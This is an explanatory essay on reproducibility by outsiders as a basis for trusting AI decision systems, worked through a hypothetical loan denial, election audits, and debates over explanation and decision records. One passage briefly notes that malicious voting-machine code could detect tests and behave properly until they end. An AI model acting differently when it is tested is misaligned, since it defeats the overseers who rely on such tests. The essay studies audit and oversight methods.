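# Reproducibility by outsiders as a standard for trusting AI decision systems

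## What it means for an outsider to reproduce an AI decision

An AI decision system is software that takes the record of a case, such as a loan application or a benefit claim, and returns a decision using a model learned from past data. Banks, hospitals, school districts and welfare agencies run such systems. The people affected usually cannot inspect them, and often the operators cannot say much about how they work either. One proposed remedy is reproducibility by outsiders, which means that someone who does not work for the operator, perhaps an auditor or the applicant, should be able to obtain the decision again. Proponents argue that a decision reproduced this way deserves some trust even though nobody can say how the model reached it. People use phrases like "obtain the decision again" to mean at least four different things, and what the standard requires depends on which one is meant.

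### How the systems reach a decision

The simplest kind of system is a scoring model. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, built one from real credit applications. It takes five facts about an applicant, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a risk score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅)))

A fixed rule then approves scores below 0.45, denies scores of 0.55 or more, and refers the ones in between. Anyone who has the weights, the five facts and the two cutoffs can redo the sum on a pocket calculator.

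In the other kind of system a language model, a far larger model that continues text, writes the verdict in words. The deployer first assembles a prompt: a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the applicant usually does not see, followed by the applicant's file. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through the model. The model's weights, often billions of learned numbers, fix together with its code what it computes. Out comes one score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The software turns the logits z into probabilities:

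pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Suppose that where the verdict belongs, "deny" has a logit of 2.0, "refer" 1.5 and "approve" 0, and that every other token has a negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 57, 35 and 8 per cent. At 0.5, they are about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. At zero, by convention, the software takes the highest-scoring token. Above zero, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, using a number called the seed to determine the draws. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one until the verdict is complete, so a different draw early on can change all the text that follows.

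Strictly speaking the model's part ends with the probabilities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assign the choosing of a token to the surrounding system, and the distinction has practical weight, because the deployer controls that part or rents it from somebody who does. Han ran a small language model on a local machine over 32 invented financial cases. With the temperature at zero, every case got the same verdict every time, 320 runs in all. With the temperature left unset and the seed varied, the average share of runs that agreed with a case's commonest verdict fell to 91 per cent. (Rounding in the hardware can disturb the logits as well.)

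### One loan, four checks

Suppose a bank uses a language model of this sort, and on 3 March a customer named Marta Lind applies for a loan of $12,000. The system returns "deny" and a paragraph that cites a late payment two years earlier. Lind finds this odd and takes the decision to an outside auditor.

The auditor might begin by re-running the decision, which means executing the same system on the same recorded input to see whether it gives the same result. This requires the prompt, model version, settings and seed as they stood on 3 March. If the re-run produces the same denial word for word, the auditor has evidence that the declared system produced it from the declared file and that no employee changed the result afterwards. If it produces an approval, the record is wrong or incomplete, or the system does not behave as the bank supposes. A re-run tests whether this was the system used,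 not whether one late payment should be enough to deny an application.

Repeating a decision is a different exercise, in which the auditor measures stability by giving today's system Lind's file many times and counting the verdicts. With the logits above and a temperature of 1, a hundred runs would yield about 57 denials, 35 referrals and 8 approvals, and Lind would learn that luck played a large part in her result. A hundred denials would largely rule out luck, but not error. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a robot in an automated laboratory "can repeat a systematic error with exceptional precision".

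To find out whether the denial was right, the auditor needs a second decision on the same file from a different system or person that has not seen the first. If an experienced loan officer would have approved Lind, she has a reason to contest the denial, although either decision could be the mistaken one. Even systems built on the same model can disagree. Han ran the 32 invented cases through one small language model, either as a single call or as a chain of ten agents with different roles, in which the last agent gave the verdict based on reports passed down the chain. At zero temperature, each arrangement repeated its own verdicts every time, but the two agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases. Because they shared a model, neither was a properly independent check on the other, but repeating the runs alone would not have revealed a problem with either.

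Finally, in re-testing, an outsider tests a developer's claim about how well or how safely a system performs. If the vendor advertises that its system decides 95 per cent of applications correctly, the auditor collects applications with known outcomes, runs the system on them and counts the correct decisions. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) uses "reproducibility" in this sense, with external teams recreating and interrogating a system to verify its developer's claims. The claim may well be true, but Lind's application could still be among the 5 per cent that the system decides wrongly.

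### The system of today and the system of 3 March

Han measures repeating, which concerns the system as it is now, separately from re-running, which concerns the system as it was. To measure current reproducibility, one runs each case several times today, takes the share of runs that gave that case's most common verdict, and averages these shares over the cases. A system that always gives the same verdict on the same case scores 1. With three possible verdicts, no system can score below a third, so middling scores make a system look steadier than it is. Historical reproducibility is the share of past cases in which a run today gives the original decision.

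A system can give the same answer every time it is run and still not let an outsider reproduce a past decision. Han showed this in an experiment with no language model and no randomness. He fitted the five-variable scoring model on 5,808 applications, refreshed it on 7,745 using the same code and cutoffs, and compared the two versions on 1,937 applications that neither had seen. The versions scored .7901 and .7899 on the usual measure of how well a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones, yet 23 decisions changed. For example, the old version denied case 2270 with a score of .5580, while the new one referred it with a score of .5488. Each version gave the same result in all ten runs. All 23 cases had started within .0161 of a cutoff, so the changes affected only borderline applicants, who are the most likely to dispute a decision. An auditor who has only the new version cannot reproduce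 the denial of case 2270 or get reasons for it, because the new version can only explain its own decision to refer the case.

The bank in that example could have kept the old model, but a bank that rents a language model over the internet may not be able to, since the provider replaces models on its own schedule. Han put the 32 invented cases to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The most common verdict in each case stayed the same through the second release, but after that only 29 of the 32 matched the original. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, says that re-running a prompt on a hosted model next month "is a new experiment". The rules around a model change too. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), on a control layer for companies' agents, distinguishes testing the current software on frozen inputs from reconstructing the decision under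 the policy in force at the time, and notes that they "answer different audit questions". Lind needs the reconstruction because her complaint is about the decision on 3 March, while the test is more useful to the bank's next applicant.

### The scientists' words

Scientists have disagreed for decades about what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces one usage to the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout, for whom reproducing a result meant running the same software on the same data, a task that needed no expertise. Analytical chemists had long used the word to mean nearly the opposite, agreement between different laboratories with different equipment. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing, first adopted the chemists' meaning, then swapped its definitions of the two terms in *New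 Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020).

| Who does what | Claerbout | ACM until May 2020 | ACM since |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team repeats its own computation | no term | repeatability | repeatability |
| Another team uses the original code and data | reproducibility | replicability | reproducibility |
| Another team builds its own | replicability | reproducibility | replicability |

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses "reproducibility" to mean that a model's answers stay consistent when someone rewords the question.

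*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) is probably the most careful attempt to define reproducibility for AI. It calls an experiment reproducible if independent investigators who follow the original team's documentation reach the same conclusions. If the original team gets its own result again, the experiment is only repeatable. A reproduction may match the original's raw outcome, only its analysis, or only its conclusion. The documentation may be text alone, text with code, text with data, or all three. Reproduction gets easier as the original team shares more, but agreement reached from the text alone is stronger evidence that the conclusion holds generally, because it does not depend on one piece of code or one set of data.

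Re-testing fits this definition best. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) adopt the definition in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* and estimate that the reproducible share of papers at five leading AI conferences rose from 28 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. They infer these shares from what the papers document and the results of an earlier trial, in which outsiders reproduced six of seven papers that shared code and data, and five of fifteen that shared only data. The trend is therefore more believable than the exact figures.

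Gundersen says that when other people execute the same program on the same hardware, it means "only that someone else pushes a button", and has little if any value. This seems right for science, because a scientist wants to know whether a hypothesis holds, and repeating the same computation adds no new evidence for it. Lind, however, wants to know what happened to one application on one day, and a stranger re-running the program would give her just the evidence she needs.

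### Felten's accountable algorithm

The computer scientist Ed Felten made that purpose into a standard in September 2012, in two posts on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The first, Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*, distinguishes transparency from accountability, which people tend to confuse. Transparency means that the public knows what the algorithm is, while accountability means that the public can check whether officials executed it correctly in a particular case. The next day's post, Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms: An Example* (2012), defines an algorithm as accountable if "a skeptical member of the public" can check after any run that the output was correct.

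If the algorithm is public and deterministic and the inputs are known, a sceptic can run it herself. Teachers in Houston could not do this because the formula that scored them was secret. Random decisions are harder to check. In Felten's example, an airport searches 5 per cent of travellers at random, and a traveller wants to know that she was picked by chance and not because a guard disliked her. In the morning the security agency chooses a number R, which it keeps secret so that travellers cannot predict who will be searched. It also publishes a cryptographic commitment to R, which hides the number but prevents the agency from changing it. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number, Q. The day's key is K = R + Q, and the agency cannot steer it because R was fixed before the roll. A public function S(K, N) takes the key and the traveller's identifier N and returns yes for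 about one identifier in twenty. In the evening the agency opens the commitment to reveal R, and anyone can compute K, then S, and compare the result with whether the traveller was selected.

K serves the same purpose as the random seed in a language model. A bank that picks its seeds in private could try new ones until it got the decision it wanted, keep the last seed, and pass any re-run. Sealing the seed as Felten describes would remove this loophole, provided the rest of the computation repeats exactly. Felten says the method detects cheating afterward but does not prevent it. It also does not test whether the declared algorithm is acceptable, so an airport whose published rule was to search everyone named Lind would pass.

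### Mechanistic understanding

None of these checks provides mechanistic understanding, which is an experimentally tested account of which internal computations in a model produce its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for such an account. It must explain the model itself, not the sampling or other machinery around it. It must also refer to things really present in the model, trace causes step by step from input to output without gaps, and make predictions that could fail. An account of Lind's denial would identify which internal features responded to the late payment and how they raised the score of "deny". An experimenter could then suppress those features and see whether the score fell.

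The model wrote the paragraph that came with Lind's denial token by token, as it wrote the verdict, and the paragraph may or may not describe what determined the decision. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* that nothing guarantees that such generated rationales are causally correct. Such rationales can also be persuasive when the verdict is a fluke. In one of 960 runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Han saw a clear approval turn into a referral, which the model plausibly justified by citing a single delinquency. The five-variable model's stated reasons have better support. Han changed one factor at a time in case 2270, and in three such trials the old version's score dropped below .55 and the denial became a referral, as the stated reasons implied. That test needed the old version, so in this case Han had to be able to reproduce the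 decision before checking its explanation.

An outsider can reproduce a large model's output without understanding how the model produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a researcher who has a network's weights can compute its output for any input and repeat any experiment on it exactly, and still not know how it works. Anthropic can re-run its own models as often as it likes, but wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that their learned strategies "arrive inscrutable to us". Conversely, a complete account of the bank's model would explain why "deny" had a 57 per cent chance, but would not show whether the bank ran that model on 3 March, or whether it drew only once.

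Lind would probably be satisfied to know that the bank treated her file the way it says it did. A regulator needs to know more, because it has to decide whether the bank may keep using the system on applicants unlike any the system has processed before. For which purposes of oversight would reproduction be enough?

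## The case for checking results instead of understanding the mechanism

A regulator that cannot explain how a bank's model works might still approve it because its decisions turn out well. Several philosophers and lawyers defend this approach, and their reasons are also the best ones for letting outsiders' checks stand in for mechanistic understanding. Assembled from their work, the argument runs as follows:

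1. People can have good reason to trust a process without knowing how it works, if they have good evidence that it is reliable.
2. Outsiders can get such evidence about an AI decision system by comparing its decisions with the truth.
3. Bringing a more accurate system into a decision leads to better decisions.
4. Operators owe the people affected a correct decision, not an account of how the system reached it.

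So regulators, auditors and courts can oversee AI decision systems by checking results, and need not understand the mechanism.

The premises need separate tests, because someone could agree that nobody has to understand how aspirin works and still doubt that anyone can check whether the denial of Marta Lind's loan was correct.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still do not know for certain how lithium steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London drew on this history to argue against a general demand for explanations from medical AI. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarizes his argument before opposing it. London argues that medicine often has no theory of why a treatment works, so it makes little sense to hold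 software to a higher standard, and that a less accurate system that doctors can explain will leave more patients undiagnosed or send more of them for needless tests. Theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would keep a cancer from returning, and it took clinical trials to prove them wrong.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make a similar point about paracetamol. People trust it because of its trials and the agencies that supervise them, though few could say what it does in the body. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, extends the point to human experts. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan, her training and her past accuracy, but no one, including her, can list everything in her brain that produced the diagnosis.

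All this supports the first premise, but the evidence for a drug comes from demanding tests. In a trial, researchers assign the drug at random, choose in advance which outcome to measure, and follow both groups. Next year's tablet will contain the same molecule as the one in the trial, whereas the provider of a hosted model may have replaced the model by then. The analogy therefore supports trust in an AI system only if somebody has tested it on the kind of cases it will decide, and only while it stays the same.

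Computational reliabilism is a theory of what should count as good evidence. It adapts an older philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can describe the process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this view to computer simulations and named four sources of reliability: verification that the code does what its developers specified and validation of its output against the world; tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions; a history of successful or unsuccessful use; and expert knowledge. Durán extended the theory to machine learning in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (2023) and *Beyond transparency* (2025). *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds another indicator, how well people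 and an AI system perform together.

These indicators require more than a high test score. One of Durán's examples is a system that infers criminality from photographs of faces. Even if it did well on its test data, it would not be reliable in his sense, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality. Computational reliabilism is therefore further from pure outcome checking than it first appears. Someone has to know enough about crime to see that the good score must be an accident of the data, even though no one has to know what happens inside the model. Buijsman adds that having a good reason to believe an output is not enough to justify acting on it in a high-risk setting.

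Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a bolder claim, that the ability to run a model at will, without seeing inside it, is both necessary and sufficient for trust. For Shen, one always trusts a system to fulfil some particular contract, such as deciding 95 per cent of applications correctly, and the degree of trust is a probability:

P(the system fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

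Testers can measure performance directly if they have plenty of cases from the real task with known answers. An auditor who finds 95 per cent of decisions correct in a random sample of 1,000 knows the true rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. With a sample of 100, the margin is about 4 points. Shen accepts that testers who have no such cases can only infer the system's performance from how it behaves on something else. He also grants that interpretable models have advantages when data are scarce or when nobody can state the contract exactly. Both conditions are common in public administration, where the question is often what a fair decision would be.

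### Counting the ballots

Elections are the clearest practical example of trusting a result without understanding the software that produced it. After the disputed American presidential election of 2000, many jurisdictions bought machines that recorded and counted votes electronically, with no paper record. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Declaration of Software Independence* that an error in such a machine could change the outcome without leaving a trace. Inspecting the code was not a real remedy, because the work is extremely difficult, vendors often restrict access, and even a perfect inspection would not prove that every machine ran the inspected version on election day.

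Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed a different standard. A voting system is software-independent if any change that a software fault makes to the result can be detected, even if nobody has noticed the fault itself. Rivest (2008), in a paper of the same title, summarized this as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". American federal guidelines adopted the principle in 2021.

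The usual way to meet the standard is a paper ballot. A voter marks it and feeds it into a scanner, which adds up the votes. Officials later read a random sample of ballots by hand and compare them with the scanner's results, or recount them all. Suppose a faulty scanner misread 2 per cent of the ballots, and auditors compare 200 random ballots with the scanner's record of each. The chance that they find no error is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent, and they don't need to see any code. If the scanner is faulty, a full count of the paper ballots gives the right result without a new vote. Rivest calls a system that also allows this kind of correction strongly software-independent.

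Jamroga and colleagues give the idea a formal definition. Let S be the correct software, S′ any altered version and v the votes. In the stronger of their basic versions, every run E′ of the system with S′ must satisfy this condition:

result(E′) is a result that S could have produced from v, or audit(E′) = fail

They also require that an audit return "fail" only when the outcome is wrong. Otherwise, a system that rejected every election would meet their requirements.

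The method works because anyone can count an independent record of the truth. Voters make that record before the scanner handles it, and people who otherwise disagree can agree on the count. The method is weaker when a machine prints the ballot, because voters rarely check the printout and are unlikely to notice a changed vote. Jamroga and colleagues also distinguish a verifiable system from a verified election. For an election to be verified, people must guard the ballots, carry out the audit, and act if it fails.

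Rivest considered other checks on voting machines, which happen to resemble the ones open to Lind's auditor, and thought none of them an adequate substitute:

- Officials can confirm that a machine is running the certified version, much as a re-run helps to confirm which model a bank used. The certified version may contain errors of its own.
- They can test machines with known votes during the election, as in re-testing. Thorough tests are impracticable, and malicious code might detect the test and behave properly until it is over.
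- They can have machines from different vendors record the same votes, which amounts to a second decision. This is hard to arrange, and the result still depends on software.

A recount is better than all of these because it compares the result with the votes. A bank's decision record is more like the memory of a paperless voting machine, because the bank's own software writes it. A re-run that matches the record cannot show whether Lind would have repaid.

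### Decisions with no ballots to count

Repayment is the nearest thing a loan has to a paper ballot, but only approved applicants can repay. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and denies 400, and 540 of the 600 borrowers repay. Then 540 approvals were right and 60 were wrong. The record doesn't show how many of the 400 denials were right, because those applicants never had the chance to repay. The system decided 940 cases correctly if all 400 would have defaulted, and 540 if all 400 would have repaid. Its accuracy is therefore between 54 and 94 per cent, and ten times as many applications in the same proportions would not narrow that range.

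The bank could narrow the uncertainty about the system's accuracy by lending to 40 of the denied applicants, picked at random. If 28 of them repaid, about 70 per cent of all denials would have been mistaken, give or take 14 points, and the system's accuracy would be around 66 per cent. A bank can afford this experiment, but a judge can hardly release defendants at random to test a forecast of reoffending.

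How far outsiders can check results thus depends on the decision:

| Decision | What could reveal a mistake | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner counts votes | Paper ballots | Little, if officials keep the ballots safe |
| A model screens a mammogram | Biopsy or further scans | Missed cancers, until the patient falls ill |
| A bank rules on a loan | Repayment | Denied applicants who would have repaid |
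| An agency flags welfare claims | What investigators find | Errors in claims that nobody investigated |
| A court detains a defendant on a forecast | Conduct after release | Detained people who would have stayed out of trouble |
| A district scores a teacher | Partial evidence, such as pupils' later results | Whether the score measures good teaching at all |
| A hospital ranks patients for a kidney | Survival after the transplant | Whether the order was fair |

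In the last two rows, data is missing, but people also disagree about what makes a good teacher or a fair queue, and no record could resolve that disagreement.

Even when a record of outcomes exists, it can mislead, because decisions change outcomes. A model trained on hospital data can learn that pneumonia patients with asthma rarely die, but the reason is that hospitals send them straight to intensive care. The recorded deaths would confirm the model's forecast, yet a hospital that relied on it to send these patients home would endanger them. Someone who could read the model's rule about asthma might notice the problem before anyone died.

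This limits the proposal in *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) to make validation, which means ensuring that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, a central part of regulation. The paper sorts systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. A well-tested deep-learning system may be valid but opaque. A transparent system without enough testing is only "pre-valid" and belongs in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with lighter rules. Regulators would require validation before and after deployment, independent bodies would carry it out, and developers would be liable for failures. *Beyond Explainability* notes that the European Union's AI Act and the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk already call for testing.

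The scheme is attractive where the test cases have right answers, as many diagnostic scans do. But Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel give no method for cases where the answers are missing, and checking for consistency doesn't solve this, since a system can be consistently wrong about the people it turns away. One of their own examples is a flawed credit-scoring system that penalises certain groups, and they say nobody could identify the source of the bias without explainability. They warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and they leave open how far anyone can assess validity in systems that keep changing.

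### Accurate systems and the people who use them

Even a good record of accuracy would not establish the third premise. In high-stakes settings, a person usually decides what to do with the system's output, and Buijsman collects evidence that the two together can do worse than either would alone. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help, and 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from a system that was itself right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with the advice, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

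Other people rely on a system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those using a system that was 85 per cent accurate put in less effort and assessed candidates less well than those using one that was 75 per cent accurate. Among 758 business consultants, those who used GPT-4 did 23 per cent worse than their unaided colleagues on a problem where the model missed part of the context. Today's models would do better on that problem, but users of a better model also have less reason to stay alert.

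A defender of outcome checking can reply that we should measure the decisions that people and the system make together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* counts this joint performance as an indicator of reliability, and such measurements revealed the recruiters' problem. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these difficulties, outcomes give no reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain.

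Buijsman's case that explanations would improve outcomes is weaker than his case that accuracy does not guarantee good ones. Standard explanation methods, which show users how much each factor mattered or what change would have altered the result, have brought little or no improvement in experiments. Buijsman replies that these methods fail to explain, since people who see them get no better at predicting what the system will do. He gives more weight to a few studies in which over-reliance fell when researchers designed explanations to make a particular task easier to check. In another study, people who had received only a chatbot's answers kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped, and explanations seemed to reduce that risk. His reply is reasonable, but it leaves the benefit of real understanding largely untested.

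Buijsman also argues that institutions need explanations to correct their mistakes. An applicant who accepts every fact in her file may still object to the reasoning, but she can hardly do so without knowing what it was. Developers could also repair a system more easily if they knew why it failed. The reply is that the cause of an error is often obvious from the error itself. When Tesla's software mistook a full moon for an amber traffic light, people could guess why without inspecting the network. Buijsman accepts this example but expects most errors to be subtler. He also admits that hopes of precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because developers can do little to a faulty model except retrain it, and changes to its internal parts can have unintended effects.

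### What the bank owes the applicant

Suppose Lind would have defaulted, so the denial of her loan was correct. Buijsman discusses a group of philosophers who would say the bank still owes her its reasons. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for their interests, plan their lives under a set of rules and hold others to account for mistakes. Seth Lazar argues that anyone who uses AI to exercise power over people must do so legitimately, and that good results do not make power legitimate. Both arguments would apply even to a system that never made a mistake, so showing that a system is accurate does not answer either one.

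One reply is that an operator can meet these demands by publishing what its system is meant to achieve, how often it errs and whom the errors hurt. Buijsman, who helped develop this approach, now thinks it addresses only half the problem. It lets people challenge the system as a whole, but Lind wants to challenge one decision.

A more damaging reply is that the available explanations are not what people think they are. Babic and Cohen (2023) make this argument in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* about software that explains an opaque model after the fact. A common tool, LIME, takes one applicant's case, examines how the model behaves on similar inputs, fits a simple straight-line model to that behaviour and reports the simple model's weights as the explanation. A straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere. If a risk score rose with the square of an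 applicant's debt ratio, the line would have a slope of 0.4 for an applicant with a ratio of 0.2 and 1.6 for one with a ratio of 0.8. Debt would seem four times as important in the second explanation as in the first, although the same rule had scored both applicants.

SHAP, another common tool, splits a score among the facts in the file the way riders might split a taxi fare. In an example from Babic and colleagues, Alice adds $10 to the fare if she books first and $5 if she joins Bob, while Bob adds $15 if he books first and $10 if he joins Alice. Each pays the average of their two amounts, so Alice pays $7.50 and Bob pays $12.50. The shares add up to the $20 fare, but they do not describe how the taxi company set its prices.

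Babic and Cohen conclude that such explanations are neither unique nor sincere and come too late. A Canadian bill of 2022 would have entitled people to the "reasons or principal factors" behind an automated prediction, which these tools often cannot supply. Babic and Cohen would use a simple model where one will do and openly accept any loss of accuracy. That loss may be smaller than people assume, since the studies Buijsman cites found no clear trade-off. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) also defends interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice".

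*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate after-the-fact explanation can make doctors and AI more accurate together. Peters holds that developers can test whether an explanation is faithful, for example by masking the factors it names and seeing whether the output changes, or by comparing several methods. Such tests are a fair answer to the complaint about sincerity, but outsiders can run them only if, like Han with case 2270, they have the version of the model that made the decision.

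Babic and colleagues instead distinguish motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which show that the act was right. They think people are owed a justification in terms of normative reasons. They compare this to an appeals court, which reviews whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover what really moved the judge. They would have humans write the justifications, and would require them for sensitive decisions such as allocating organs, but not for every automated stock trade.

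It is useful to distinguish how a system reached a decision from whether the decision was justified. Suppose Lind's late payment pushed the model's score towards "deny". That would explain how the system reached its decision, but no study of the model's internals can show whether one late payment is a good enough reason to refuse a loan. How the decision came about can still matter, however. American law treats government agencies more strictly than trial judges. Under SEC v. Chenery, a 1943 Supreme Court ruling that Babic and Cohen themselves cite, judges may uphold an agency's action only for the reasons the agency had at the time. A welfare office that denied a claim on a bad ground and thought of a good one later would lose. Even when an appeals court reviews a trial judge's decision, evidence that the judge took a bribe would matter, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge.

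Illegal discrimination is the obvious counterpart of a bribe in an AI system. A bank could give a respectable justification for every denial and still hold some groups to a stricter standard than others. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, whose argument Buijsman reports, replies that the distribution of outcomes is enough to expose such a bias, and that developers can correct it without explaining the model. That works when the auditor knows which groups to compare. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent rule for allocating kidneys that is fair except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a rule does not always lead to trust, since people who read this one would trust it less. But those readers would be right to trust it less, and they would find the fault by reading the rule. An auditor with only the results would have to think of checking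 whether outcomes varied with the car a patient drove.

Some justifications also rest on a claim about how the decision was made. In another of their examples, 50 older white patients in poor health fill the first 50 places in a queue for kidneys, and 50 younger black patients in good health fill the rest. The hospital might justify this by saying that a fair lottery set the order. A fair lottery would separate the two groups in this way about once in 10²⁹ draws, so the patients would have good reason to ask for proof that one took place. Felten's sealed number and public dice would provide that proof, unlike an account of fairness alone.

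Buijsman's own solution is to change what the opaque system does. He describes a health insurer where a model automatically pays high-scoring claims and staff regularly check these payments. An employee decides all other claims without AI, so anyone whose claim is rejected can get the reasons from the person who rejected it. A bank could handle loans the same way. The model would only approve loans, and outsiders could check its approvals against repayment records. Denials leave no such record, but they would come from a loan officer who has to defend them. Outsiders would still have to watch whether officers read files less generously when they know the model didn't approve them, and whether the model approves some kinds of applicant more readily than others, leaving the rest to face the stricter human review.

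## What has to be recorded: prompts, context and model versions

Marta Lind's auditor cannot re-run her denial from the application form alone. Before the model output "deny" on 3 March, the bank's software may have requested her payment history from a credit bureau, searched the bank's lending policy for relevant passages, and put both into the prompt with the form. In a system with several agents, one agent may have summarised all of this for another, which then made the decision. Each of these steps affected what the model computed, so the decision record, meaning everything stored about one decision that a later re-run would need, has to cover them all.

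### From the application form to the cutoff

| What the record needs | In Lind's case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The form as the software received it | The auditor tests a different file, perhaps one in which a clerk has since corrected her income |
| System prompt | The bank's standing instructions | The model follows today's instructions, which may treat late payments differently |
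| Retrieved documents | The passages from the lending policy | A new search finds the current policy |
| Tool responses | The credit bureau's reply | A new query returns a newer payment history |
| Messages between agents | The summary that the deciding agent received | Nobody can find the step at which a different result began |
| Exact model version | The release, and access to it | Another model decides |
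| Decoding settings | Temperature and seed | The software makes a new draw, which on the probabilities assumed earlier is something other than "deny" 43 times in 100 |
| Decision thresholds | The cutoffs, if the model gives a score | The score matches, but nobody knows which decision it led to |

The system prompt is easy to keep in the wrong form, because it may be a template that the software completes just before running the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps start every conversation with a prompt that supplies facts such as the current date. Suppose the bank's prompt also includes the date, and tells the model to ignore late payments more than thirty months old. Lind's late payment was two years old on 3 March. If the bank kept only the template, a re-run a year later would fill in the new date, the payment would be three years old, and the model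 might well approve her. The auditor would suspect tampering, although the bank had only failed to keep the original date.

The auditor also has to give the model the credit bureau reply that the bank received in March, because a new query would show any payments Lind has made since and might add another credit check to her file. Han froze the replies of all tools in his multi-agent experiments, so changed data could not explain a changed verdict.

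Messages between agents have to be recorded because the agent that decides may never receive the application. In Han's basic chain, only the first three agents read the case. If an early agent leaves Lind's second income out of its summary, an agent that receives only the summary cannot put it back. An auditor who has every message can give each agent its original input and find the first agent whose output differs from the record. If she has only the final verdict, she can tell that something changed but not at which agent.

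Han states the least that a record must hold as an inequality:

H(B) ≥ H(T | Y)

Y is the decision, T is the process that led to it, in as much detail as the audit requires, and B is the stored record. H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose an auditor knows only that the verdict was "deny" and thinks the deciding agent is equally likely to have received any of four summaries. The record must then hold at least two bits, enough to pick one out of four. Each further agent that drops material details increases the number of bits required. A record can meet this condition and still be inadequate for the audit, since a bank could store any quantity of logs that do not identify the summary.

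Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, describe "unwitting opacity", in which the people who build and run a system do not think to record what a later review will need. They also warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can hide the part that matters. Their own list covers more than a re-run requires, from the commissioning of the system through the choice of training data and the testing to the effects of the decisions. This seems right if the aim is to judge the bank and not just its software, because a re-run will apply a cutoff of .55 even if nobody at the bank had a reason for it.

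### Instructions that the applicant does not see

An instruction to treat any late payment in the past three years as serious might be enough to cause Lind's denial. An auditor who ran her file through the same weights without that instruction could get an approval.

Several parties may have written such instructions. The company that trains a model writes a system prompt for its own chatbot. A bank that rents the model through an API (an interface that lets one company's software call another's) sends its own instructions or those of the vendor that sold it the credit system. Lind deals only with the bank and may not know that the vendor exists.

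Operators tend to keep these texts private. When Anthropic began publishing its apps' prompts in 2024, Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* described this as a departure from the industry's usual secrecy. One motive for secrecy is commercial. Cobbe and colleagues cite an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system came from a third party and was protected intellectual property. A bank might add that applicants who knew its instructions could tailor their applications to them. That is a reason not to publish a prompt, but it hardly justifies withholding the prompt from an auditor, much less failing to keep a copy.

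According to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, Anthropic and xAI were among the few major AI companies with public system prompts by May 2025. Anthropic's archive would not help Lind, because it covers the Claude apps and its updates do not apply to the API, which a bank's software would use. Even for the apps, Anthropic publishes only one version of current models' core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Some models have several dated entries, so a reader can follow that version over time, but someone who had web search on could not assume that the model received the published text.

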